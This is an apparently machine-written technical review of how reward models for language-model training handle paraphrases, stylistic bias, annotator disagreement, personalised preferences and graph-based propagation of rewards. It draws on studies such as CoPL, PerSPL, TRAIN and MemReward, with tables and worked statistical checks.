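| Category | Original, standard | Original, with penalty | Transformed, standard | Transformed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
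| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original texts in every category, and in safety it lowered accuracy on the transformed texts too. However, when the researchers used each model to select the highest-scoring of 64 responses to a prompt, the penalised model's selections beat the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. A language model judged these comparisons, so they are evidence only about AI judgements.

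Adding the paraphrases to the training data with the original scores, a form of pseudo-labelling, helped less than the penalty. In ordinary chat, transformation reduced accuracy by an average of 15.3 points for the standard model, 12.2 with the added paraphrases and 7.9 with the penalty. The penalty may work better because it rewards consistency directly, while the added examples only train the model to match the same target twice.

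Paraphrase edges are reliable only if the paraphrases keep the meaning. In the robot study, two people examined 210 machine-written rewordings and, between them, marked 25 (12%) as changing the meaning. Three language models screened the same rewordings, and Jeung and colleagues discarded any that at least one model had flagged. This removed 24 of the 25 faulty rewordings and 17 that the people had accepted, leaving 169. The texts were short instructions, and longer chatbot answers offer more room for small changes of meaning.

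Paraphrase edges are reliable, but each one only joins a labelled response to a reworded version of itself. The graph therefore consists of many small, separate pieces, and labels can't spread to responses that a language model wrote independently. The edges make a reward model more consistent, but they can't replace labels on new responses. Any wider benefit has to come from the model's ability to generalise.

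### Reducing the influence of style

Penalising changes under rewording addresses only one of the two kinds of small edit. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models on examples of both. A language model rewrote answers to make a single quality, such as factual accuracy, better or worse, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version. The researchers also attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled them as ties, since neither answer was relevant any more and only superficial differences remained. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, and the models were also more robust on *reWordBench*. People did not confirm the added labels, which came from the procedure and the language model.

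Other methods change how much each human-labelled pair counts in training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to edit the chosen response's formatting, length or tone, and aims to preserve its content. It then measures how much the edit shifts the reward model's preference, and gives less weight to pairs with large shifts. It repeats this check during training because the model's weaknesses change. When the weights were calculated only once, before training, the model did worse than one trained without reweighting.

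In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) observe that the longer response wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. They estimate how extra weight on each training pair would affect a reward model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of *RM-BENCH*. They do this by sampling many slightly altered versions of the trained model and measuring how the loss on the pair varies with the loss on each part. They then retrain the model with weights chosen to make it worse on Easy comparisons and better on Hard ones.

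The table compares these methods with the best model in the original *RM-BENCH* study and with two later models from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. All figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2024 (8 billion parameters) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted by Wang and colleagues | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
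| Qwen3-4B, standard | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, *DynaCF* | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, *DynaCF* | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B with extra data | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Style gives no clue in the Normal column, so it helps to interpret the others. In the Gemma experiment, accuracy rose by 14 points on Hard comparisons, but it fell by 14 points on Easy ones and slightly on Normal ones. The reweighted model relies less on style but is no better at finding errors. *RM-BENCH* also supplied the target for the reweighting, so it is not an independent test of the gain. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. *DynaCF* raised Normal accuracy as well, by 3.8 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger, which suggests some improvement in judging content.

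The Skywork results supersede the 2024 findings. With 26 million curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 86.5% on Hard comparisons. A version also trained on pairs whose labels the researchers had judged wrong and reversed reached 93.5%. A reward model can therefore learn to separate a correct answer from a subtly wrong one, even when the wrong one is better presented. This took far more labelled data than a developer turning to label propagation is likely to have. The starting model also mattered, since one based on Qwen3-8B reached only 70.1% after training on the same 26 million pairs.

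All these methods treat style as a nuisance, but some people care about it. One user may want a brief answer and another a detailed one, and both answers may be correct. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on such preferences by varying only the style and holding correctness fixed. The best of 24 models picked the preferred response in 69.97% of pairs. A model that ignored style completely would have no basis for choosing between the responses in this test, and neither would a graph whose embeddings had lost all information about style. Whether a difference is a nuisance therefore depends partly on whose preferences the developer wants to predict.

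## People who disagree about the same response

Two people can read the same response with equal care and judge it differently, so a response may have no single correct label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey of the statistics behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, describe the feedback as "noisy, subjective, and often heterogeneous". Averaging over neighbours reduces noise, but it also hides real differences between people, and we often can't tell from the labels whether a disagreement comes from noise or from a real difference.

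### Random error and real division

If everyone prefers response A to B, but each labeller clicks the wrong button 20% of the time, the majority of nine labels on equally good neighbours is wrong only 2% of the time. If nobody misclicks and 20% of people prefer B, the labels look the same, but averaging them removes a real preference instead of an error.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) covers both situations with one formula. Let p_h be the chance that person h prefers A, and p* the average of p_h over the population. If m randomly chosen people each give one label, the average label has mean p* and variance

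p*(1 − p*)/m.

More labels therefore give a better estimate of p*. But p* = 0.6 could mean that every person picks A 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest never do. Two different people agree 52% of the time either way, so a developer has to ask the same person twice to tell which is true. People who choose at random with a 60% bias repeat their earlier choice 52% of the time, while people with fixed views always repeat it.

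Averaging removes errors only if they don't lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labellers have no view and answer only because the task requires it, while others form a view on the spot that depends on the wording or order of the options. In the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets, they found that inconsistency was systematically biased. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that averaging over more neighbours would preserve some of the error, although it doesn't prove that the new verdicts are right.

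Consistency checks also don't detect when people interpret the question differently. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can label consistently, and the remedy is to word the question more clearly.

### Two groups on one graph

Suppose one region of a similarity graph contains long, detailed answers. Sixty percent of the annotators like every answer there, the other 40% dislike every one, and nobody makes mistakes. A randomly chosen annotator judges each labelled response as good (1) or bad (0).

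Every propagated value is an average of these labels, so it tends to 0.6 throughout the region. If a value is an equal average of ten labels, its standard deviation is 0.15, and with 1,000 labels it is 0.015. Once the values are near 0.6, a cut-off of 0.5 labels every response good, which matches the larger group's view but is wrong for everyone in the smaller group. Adding more labels doesn't correct this, because it only brings the values closer to 0.6.

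The usual check for smoothness, which measures how often neighbouring labels agree, would be misleading here. Neighbouring labels agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, exactly the rate expected by chance, although each person's own preferences are perfectly smooth. If the developer instead collects 101 labels per response and keeps the majority verdict, about 98% of the responses are labelled "good" and neighbour agreement rises to 96%, but the predictions for the smaller group are still all wrong.

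A reward model trained on comparisons has the same problem. If 60% of people prefer a detailed answer to a short one, the Bradley–Terry model gives the detailed answer a reward that is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. Reinforcement learning then makes detailed answers more likely for everybody.

In some cases, a developer can recover the groups without knowing who gave which label. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) does this in a toy example with two kinds of annotator by fitting a model that assumes there are two. This requires the right assumptions about how the annotators behave. It also requires comparisons on many items, because a 60:40 split on a single item has too many possible explanations.

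Running propagation separately for each person would preserve their disagreements but leave very few labels per person. If 50 people supply a total of 500 labels for 50,000 responses, each person has labelled an average of 10 responses, or 0.02% of the pool. Most methods for personal preferences therefore share information between people.

### How often people disagree

Researchers usually report agreement as a kappa coefficient, which corrects for chance and, like the neighbour-agreement score, is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. A weighted version of kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about the winner on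 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

To find out why, three of the researchers read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively. Over 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. Their evidence is reasonable but indirect, because they inferred the reasons from the texts rather than asking the annotators.

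They also found that standard reward models were almost as decisive on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not solve this.

Agreement can be low even among experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.428, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348).

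The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, and its own model reaches 65.68%. The true bound is probably higher. Suppose a share m of people, at least half, prefer the same response in a pair. Two random people then agree with probability

m² + (1 − m)²,

but a model that always picks the more popular response matches a random person with probability m, which is never smaller. If the average agreement is 71.4%, the best possible accuracy lies between 71.4% and 82.7%. It is 71.4% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, and 82.7% if every pair divides them in the same proportion. Predicting the majority vote can be easier still. In a test of persuasive arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, yet an AI judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time.

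Disagreement between people adds to the graph's errors in label propagation. Suppose that in each pair, 80% of people prefer the same response, and that the majority's choice carries over to a neighbouring comparison 70% of the time. Copying the majority's choice then correctly predicts a random person's preference in the neighbouring comparison with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Copying one random person's label gives the correct prediction only 57% of the time.

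Agreement also depends on the instructions. Many projects give annotators a rubric, which probably hides some differences in taste, so high agreement under a rubric is weak evidence that users want the same thing. For the Community Alignment dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead asked 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests.

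### How many kinds of preference there are

If people differ in only a few ways, a handful of labels may be enough to identify a new person's preferences. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a short list of preferences in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For each of 18,319 choices, GPT-4o suggested reasons why the user had preferred the winner. The researchers grouped the 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories. The 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data covered more than 89% of the reasons. Clarity appeared in 48% of choices, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

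Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this as capturing over 89% of the variation between individuals, but they measured how well the categories cover reasons that a language model inferred. Fifty human raters, who were explaining other people's choices, later found these reasons plausible, choosing GPT-4o's suggestion from a list of six more than 70% of the time. The study gives some support for the idea that a short vocabulary can describe most preferences, but it does not show how people divide between, say, thoroughness and conciseness, or whether the same person wants both on different topics.

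### Connecting people through the responses they like

The most direct way to share labels between people is to connect them in a graph and assume that neighbours have similar preferences. *Graph-Based Methods for Discrete Choice* (2022) does this with a Laplacian penalty on differences between neighbours. In simulations with 100 people and 20 items, the penalty reduced the number of choices needed from each person. The simulated preferences were smooth over the network, so the experiment measures the benefit when the assumption is true.

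*CoPL* (Collaborative Preference Learning; Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph with one node per user and one per response. A positive edge joins a user to each response they preferred, and a negative edge joins them to each response they rejected, so the method doesn't require a known network of people. Two users who have judged the same response are therefore two steps apart.

A graph neural network then learns a vector for every node, starting from random values. Each round updates a user's vector using the responses they judged, and a response's vector using the users who judged it, with separate learned weights for positive and negative edges. The dot product of the two vectors predicts how much the user likes the response. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on each user's own comparisons.

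These vectors cover only responses on the graph, so CoPL also trains a language model to score new responses. The model has one add-on module that all users share and eight specialised ones. The user's vector determines which specialised module to use. For a new user with a few labels, CoPL finds existing users who liked the same responses. It averages their vectors, giving more weight to users whose predicted preferences match the new user's labels.

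The experiments used 10,000 simulated users and 25,993 pairs of responses. In one version, half the users valued helpfulness most and half valued honesty most, and each user labelled eight pairs. In the other, users were split into four groups and each labelled 16 pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on new pairs with a 2-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Two groups | Four groups |
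|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 61.8 | 56.2 |
| Best earlier personalised method | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| CoPL | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Separate model for each true group | 64.5 | 61.5 |

The pooled model behaved much as the 60:40 example predicts. With two groups, it was right on 74.5% of the pairs the groups agreed about and 49.9% of the pairs they disputed. The groups were equal in size, so siding with either one gives 50% accuracy on disputed pairs. These figures imply that the groups disputed about half the pairs. Choi and colleagues report that CoPL came close to the accuracy of the separate group models on disputed pairs and stayed accurate on the others.

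The graph network predicted the missing labels of known users on known responses with 85% accuracy for two groups and 90% for four. Choi and colleagues then used it to label every user–response pair, but training the reward model on these pseudo-labels didn't improve it. The reward model's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 62.8% with two groups and from 62.6% to 62.3% with four, although the smaller drop is within the variation between runs. The graph did help by identifying similar users. When the researchers replaced its user vectors with ones learned without the graph, the reward model's accuracy in the four-group test fell to 56.8%.

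CoPL assumes that people who like the same responses will also agree about others. But two people may both prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and still disagree about length, just as two texts may share a topic and differ in quality. Agreement on uncontroversial pairs creates edges without showing which group anyone belongs to. The simulation limits this problem because about half the pairs separate the groups, so someone with eight labels would almost always have judged at least one disputed pair. Simulated users also apply one priority to every prompt, whereas real people may agree about programming answers and disagree about political ones.

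The method also needs different people to judge the same responses. The two-group simulation has 80,000 labels on 25,993 pairs, or about three per pair. If only one person judges each pair, as in many preference datasets, no path in the graph connects different users, so labels can't spread between them.

### Correcting for who gives feedback

Even a developer who wants only the population average can misestimate it if some people are easier to recruit. *Graph-Preference Learning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses feedback from people connected by social, institutional, geographic or platform-based networks. Well-connected people may supply more of the labels, so a standard reward model learns their preferences instead of the population's. The method takes people's preference labels and their relationships to one another as inputs, and reweights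 each person's feedback to represent a chosen target population.

Suppose 60% of a population prefers detailed answers, while the other 40% prefers short ones, has three times as many contacts and is three times as likely to join the study. The smaller group then provides 1.2/(0.6 + 1.2), or two thirds, of the labels, so short answers appear to be the majority preference. Researchers who recruit through networks often correct for this by weighting each person by one over their number of contacts, which restores the 60:40 split here. The correction makes the estimate slightly less precise, so 1,000 weighted labels in this example give about the same precision as 930 labels from a random sample.

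*Graph-Preference Learning* tested its adjustment on simulated networks and on language-model preference data. The adjustment recovered the target population's preferences more accurately than standard methods and narrowed the performance gaps between language groups. These results support using it when the network is known, but a developer often doesn't know how annotators came to take part. Connections may also be a poor guide to over-representation, because someone with many friends may never use the platform that collects the feedback.

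In the two-group example, the right weights bring the propagated value back to 0.6, but that value is still an average over both groups, so every prediction for the smaller group remains wrong.

### Pseudo-labels for each user

*PerSPL* (Personalized Semi-supervised Preference Learning; Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn more about each person from unlabelled responses. It starts with a small set of comparisons from each user and a shared pool of single responses to various prompts. It uses no graph, but it has to solve one of the same problems as graph-based methods, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores.

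For example, a model may score the chosen and rejected responses 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both comparisons are correct, but any cut-off between 1 and 100 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad. PerSPL adds the penalty

λ ((f_chosen + f_rejected)/2)²

to the Bradley–Terry loss, with λ = 0.01. This pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. Full centring would change the scores in both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5, so a cut-off of zero would separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

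Training then proceeds in four steps:

1. Fit a reward model with a separate score for each user, using only the comparisons and the centring penalty.
2. For each user, fit a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that the user would have chosen the response.
3. Apply the curve to the pool. Label a response good if the probability is above a threshold, such as 0.8, and bad if it is below one minus that threshold. Leave out the rest.
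4. Restart the reward model and train it on the comparisons and the pseudo-labels together, then repeat from the second step.

The same response can therefore receive different pseudo-labels for different users.

Xu and colleagues compared PerSPL with seven other methods on four datasets. PersonalLLM uses simulated users and scores from reward models. The HelpSteer2 test simulates users by combining human ratings of five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, in different proportions. The other two datasets contain choices made by real people, 40 who judged summaries of Reddit posts and 38 who compared chatbot answers in Chatbot Arena. The table gives accuracy on comparisons from new users, who had each supplied 9 to 50 labelled pairs.

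| Method | PersonalLLM | HelpSteer2 | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, not personalised | 82.4 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 76.9 |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 89.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 78.1 |
| LoRe | 94.0 | 70.1 | 68.4 | 78.4 |
| MRM | 92.0 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | 95.5 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 81.0 |

LoRe represents each user as a mixture of a few shared scoring rules, and PerSPL adopts the same design. MRM learns a general starting point, then adapts it to a new user with a few labels. PerSPL had the highest average in every column, but its lead over the best alternative was only 0.3 points on HelpSteer2 and on the Reddit summaries. Its lead was larger on Chatbot Arena, but that test had only 571 comparisons.

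The unlabelled pool adds only a little accuracy, but PerSPL's lead on the Reddit summaries depends on it. Without the pool, PerSPL was right on 69.5% of comparisons from new users there, slightly below MRM. On HelpSteer2 and Reddit, adding the pool raised accuracy for users seen in training by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the centring penalty, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty. The penalty alone had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that undetermined score levels can make pseudo-labels harmful, and that a simple correction can make them mildly useful.

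The benefit also shrank when the pool's responses came from different language models than the labelled ones. In a PersonalLLM test with 20% of the labels deliberately flipped, the pool added 3.2 points when both sets of responses came from the same models, but only 0.7 points when all of the pool's responses came from other models.

Centring assumes that pairs on different prompts are about equally good. If both answers to one prompt are excellent and both answers to another are poor, the penalty pushes the worse excellent answer below the better poor one. Nearby responses in the pool may then get the wrong pseudo-labels. Marking every winner good and every loser bad causes a more severe form of this error.

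PerSPL also assumes that a mixture of a few shared scoring rules, between two and five in the main tests, can represent each person's preferences. A new user's labels determine only the proportions of the mixture. The HelpSteer2 test fits this assumption almost by design, since its simulated users are mixtures of five ratings. If no mixture matches a real person's preferences, the method finds the closest one, and training on confident pseudo-labels may reinforce the mistake. The results on Reddit and Chatbot Arena suggest that the approximation is useful for some real users, but 78 people are too few to show how often it fails.

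A developer may not want a model to adapt to every difference between people. In the MultiPref sample, safety refusals contributed to 16% of disputes, and a model that learns each user's preference would comply more readily for those who dislike refusals. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that personalisation can introduce up to 20% safety misalignment.

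## Experiments that spread rewards over a graph

Choi and colleagues used a graph to fill in missing preference labels and trained a reward model on them, but the model's accuracy did not improve. Two other projects reported gains from spreading rewards over a graph. One trained simulated robots, and the other trained language models, mostly on questions with known answers. Only one small test in the second project used human preferences.

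### Learning which differences matter

*Transductive Reward Inference on Graph* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIN, a method for teaching a robot from recorded behaviour. Each record pairs a state, such as the angles of the robot's joints, with the action it took. Learning also requires a reward for each record, a number for how good the action was, but labelling a million records by hand is impractical. TRAIN starts with rewards for 10% to 20% of the records and infers the rest. A simulator supplied the known rewards in the experiments, so the results do not involve human judgement.

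TRAIN makes each record a node. For every pair of nodes it computes a list of distances, one for each part of the state and each part of the action. A learned function combines the list into a single number g_ij, and the edge weight is

w_ij = exp(−g_ij) / Σ_k exp(−g_ik),

where the sum runs over all the other records, so that each node's weights add up to 1. To learn the function, TRAIN predicts each known reward as a weighted average of the other known rewards and adjusts the function to reduce the squared error. It then computes the unknown rewards with the exact formula for standard label propagation. The known rewards therefore help to determine the graph, whereas in the basic algorithm the weights depend only on the embeddings.

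The inferred rewards are averages of the known ones, so none can exceed the highest known reward, although Qu and colleagues suggest that one can. Their illustration replaces the two matrices in the formula, I − P_UU and P_UL, with two numbers that vary independently, but these numbers would have to be equal because each row of weights adds up to 1.

After TRAIN inferred the rewards, a standard algorithm learned a control policy from all the records. These policies earned the highest average return (total reward) on 36 of 41 manipulation tasks from the Meta-World simulator. The alternatives were plain imitation of the records, which uses no rewards, and two methods that initially give every unlabelled record a reward of zero.

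Another experiment varied how finely TRAIN divided the state and the action. The table shows the average return on four tasks, with plain imitation in the last column.

| Task | Both divided | Only state divided | Only action divided | Neither divided | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 4,532 | 3,158 | 2,185 | 1,034 | 2,205 |
| Sweep Into | 2,257 | 1,971 | 1,734 | 665 | 962 |
| Button Press | 3,435 | 3,145 | 2,576 | 1,089 | 1,911 |
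| Open Drawer | 4,466 | 2,998 | 2,514 | 1,727 | 1,769 |

When TRAIN used one distance for the whole state and one for the whole action, the return on Hammer fell by more than three quarters, to less than half of what imitation achieved. This version also did worse than imitation on the other three tasks, although the difference on Open Drawer was negligible. Rewards from a badly chosen distance can therefore be worse than no rewards. TRAIN mainly needed to be able to weight some parts of the state and action more than others. The formula for the individual distances hardly mattered, since the inferred rewards were about equally accurate when Qu and colleagues replaced the Euclidean distance with other norms.

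Cosine similarity between text embeddings resembles the undivided version, because it combines all the coordinates in a fixed way. The projection that Blair and colleagues fitted to votes does for text roughly what TRAIN's learned function does for robots. However, TRAIN had far more labels than most preference projects. The Hammer data contained two million records, of which 10%, or 200,000, had known rewards. The coordinates of a text embedding also don't come in meaningful groups such as joint angles and torso height, so there is no obvious way to divide them.

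### A graph of questions, reasoning and answers

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to supply missing rewards during a language model's training. In the main experiments, the model practises on mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions whose answers can be checked, and a response earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

The learning algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several responses to each question, eight in this case, and compares them with each other. A response with reward r gets the advantage

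(r − mean) / (standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. If five responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29. The algorithm makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

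Luo and colleagues kept the answer keys for 20% of the training questions (1,108 of 5,546) and hid the rest. An answer key is more useful than a preference label because it can grade any number of new responses to its question, while a preference label covers only one pair. The researchers also used the answers to 2,217 validation questions to choose between versions of the trained models, so in total they used three times as many labelled questions as the 20% figure suggests.

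The MemReward graph has separate nodes for questions, the reasoning in each response and the final answers. Each question has edges to the seven questions with the closest embeddings and to the reasoning nodes of its own responses, and each reasoning node has an edge to its answer. A graph neural network updates every node's vector twice by combining it with its neighbours' vectors. The network learns separate weights for each kind of edge and how much attention to give each neighbour. Finally, it compares the question's vector with those of the reasoning and the answer, and outputs the probability that the response is correct.

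The researchers trained this network on graded responses to the labelled questions and then froze it. During reinforcement learning, responses to labelled questions received true rewards. For each unlabelled question, the network attached the question and its responses to the graph and gave a reward of 1 to every response with a predicted probability above 0.5. Building the graph and training the network added only about three minutes of computation on one GPU.

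The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 3,329 test questions from ten benchmarks, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. All the methods used the same 20% of labels, except the last, which used all of them.

| Rewards for the unlabelled questions | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained on labelled questions only) | 62.72 | 75.67 |
| Self-training on confident responses | – | 72.55 |
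| Fine-tuned language model as a grader | 63.29 | 75.72 |
| Vote of the nearest labelled questions | 64.49 | 75.97 |
| Fixed label propagation | – | 75.97 |
| MemReward | 68.10 | 77.02 |
| True rewards | 70.47 | 79.12 |

On the larger model, MemReward closes 39% of the gap in score between training only on the labelled questions and training with all questions labelled. On the smaller model, it closes 69%. Fixed label propagation closes 9%. Luo and colleagues emphasise that MemReward reaches 97.3% of the fully labelled score on the larger model, but this is less informative because training only on the labelled questions already reaches 95.6%.

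The gain of 1.35 points on the larger model is a net difference of 45 test questions. MemReward was right and the partly labelled model wrong on 246 questions, and the reverse was true on 201. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The difference was also statistically significant across six training runs. The gain of 0.30 points from fixed label propagation is smaller than the typical variation between runs, about 0.7 points, so there is no good evidence that it helped.

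Luo and colleagues describe the averages as means over six runs, but some may come from a single run. The averages for the partly labelled model, MemReward and true rewards match the pooled totals of benchmark scores that each correspond to a whole number of questions, as scores from a single run would.

### What learned propagation can do that averaging cannot

On this graph, fixed label propagation gives all eight responses to a question the same value. Each new response is connected to the rest of the graph only through its question, and all eight have the same pattern of edges, so averaging can't separate them. The vote among nearest questions also gives them the same value, because it doesn't use the responses. GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same question, so neither method should teach the model anything about the unlabelled questions.

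Both methods scored slightly higher than training on the labelled questions alone, possibly because they repeated each question less often. Each training run had 410 steps with 128 questions per step, or 52,480 questions in total. Training on only the 1,108 labelled questions therefore uses each one about 47 times, while training on all 5,546 uses each about 9 times. If 80% of the 5,546 questions have no effect, the model still learns from the same labelled questions but with much less repetition, which may reduce overfitting. Both methods scored 75.97 on the larger model, which fits this explanation, although Luo and colleagues did not test it.

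MemReward can give different rewards to different responses to the same question because its network takes both the reasoning and the answer as input. In one published example, the question is how many days 12 pints of juice will last someone who drinks three cups a day. The model answered correctly in five of eight attempts. On the seven neighbouring questions, it got 5, 3, 0, 3, 4, 4 and 0 attempts right, an average of 34%, so averaging would have marked all eight responses wrong. The network gave the five correct responses probabilities between 0.58 and 0.77, and the three wrong ones less than 0.05. Luo and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the network separates correct responses from wrong ones this well.

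The network also passes embeddings between nodes rather than rewards. The known rewards are training targets and are not part of any node's vector. MemReward is therefore closer to a reward model that also takes similar questions as input than to label propagation in the original sense. It is also inductive, so it can score new responses.

How much the graph contributes is less clear. An ordinary neural network without a graph predicted the rewards of test responses with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the vote of nearest questions and 83.8% for MemReward. But the ordinary network was given only the question, so it could not distinguish good responses from bad ones either. The fine-tuned language model is a fairer comparison because it takes the responses as input and uses no graph. It scored 1.30 points lower than MemReward on the larger model and 4.81 points lower on the smaller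 one. This suggests the graph is useful, though one fine-tuned grader is a limited comparison.

In a further test, Luo and colleagues trained MemReward's network only on multiple-choice questions and had it predict rewards in mathematics. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 71.4% for a graph-free network that they describe as having the same inputs. When they trained on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions, the accuracies were 82.5% and 75.1%. The graph-free network's results look weak, however, because always predicting the more common reward would probably be about as accurate.

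### How often neighbours agree

As evidence that the graph is smooth, Luo and colleagues report that a question's seven nearest neighbours share its reward label 80% of the time. The agreement expected by chance depends on how common each reward is. They don't report those frequencies, but we can estimate them from the network's accuracy (0.861), precision (0.717) and recall (0.704) on the validation questions.

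Let q be the share of responses in the class for which precision and recall are reported. The network misses a fraction 1 − 0.704 of this class, which produces errors on 0.296q of all responses. It finds 0.704q correctly, and since 28.3% of its positive predictions are wrong, it also produces 0.704q × 0.283/0.717 = 0.278q false alarms. All the errors together make up 1 − 0.861 = 0.139 of the responses, so

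0.574q = 0.139,

and q is about 0.24. If edges ignored the rewards, neighbours would then agree 0.24² + 0.76², or about 63%, of the time. An agreement of 80% is therefore a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

This estimate is rough because it assumes that the rewards in the graph are split in about the same way as those in the validation set, and that the 80% refers to individual responses. By the same calculation, chance agreement ranges from about 54% to 71% on the mathematics benchmarks, where the reported agreement is 66% to 80%. On most of the multiple-choice benchmarks, chance agreement is 62% to 70% and the reported agreement is 80% to 86%.

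The graph thus seems to be smoother for multiple-choice questions than for mathematics. Yet MemReward's largest gains were in mathematics, including 14.89 points for the smaller model on one set of arithmetic word problems. Luo and colleagues attribute these gains to similar problems sharing solution strategies. If that were the main reason, the smoothest parts of the graph should have benefited most.

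Two neighbouring questions agree when the model tends to get both right or both wrong, so the agreement mostly measures how smoothly the questions' difficulty for that model varies over the graph. This is different from smoothness of preferences, because difficulty can vary smoothly even if the graph has no information about which of two responses to a question is better.

The network's accuracy during training is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Luo and colleagues present its range on the larger model, 74.9% to 77.3%, as evidence of stability. By the end of training, that model answered about 77% of test questions correctly. If its success rate on the training questions was similar, a network that marked every response correct would have been about as accurate.

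### Replacing the predictions with coin flips

Luo and colleagues tested what happens when the predicted rewards are wrong. On the smaller model, they flipped each predicted reward between 0 and 1 with a fixed probability and left the true rewards on labelled questions unchanged.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic grading, describe a simple way to measure how much information is left. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong response, and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are otherwise random, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong response is

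J = 1 − a − b.

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that ignores the response. Flipping rewards with probability p multiplies J by 1 − 2p. At p = 50%, a correct response is as likely to get a reward as a wrong one, however good the original predictions were. Above 50%, wrong responses are more likely to get a reward than correct ones.

| Predicted rewards flipped | J, relative to no flipping | Score |
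|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 68.10 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 67.38 |
| 50% | 0 | 67.09 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 58.10 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 47.10 |

Flipping half the predictions made the rewards for unlabelled questions effectively random, but the score fell by only 1.01 points, less than the usual variation between runs for this model (about 1.6 points). The score was still 4.37 points above the 62.72 of the model trained on labelled questions alone, so about 80% of MemReward's gain on this model did not depend on the graph predicting correct rewards.

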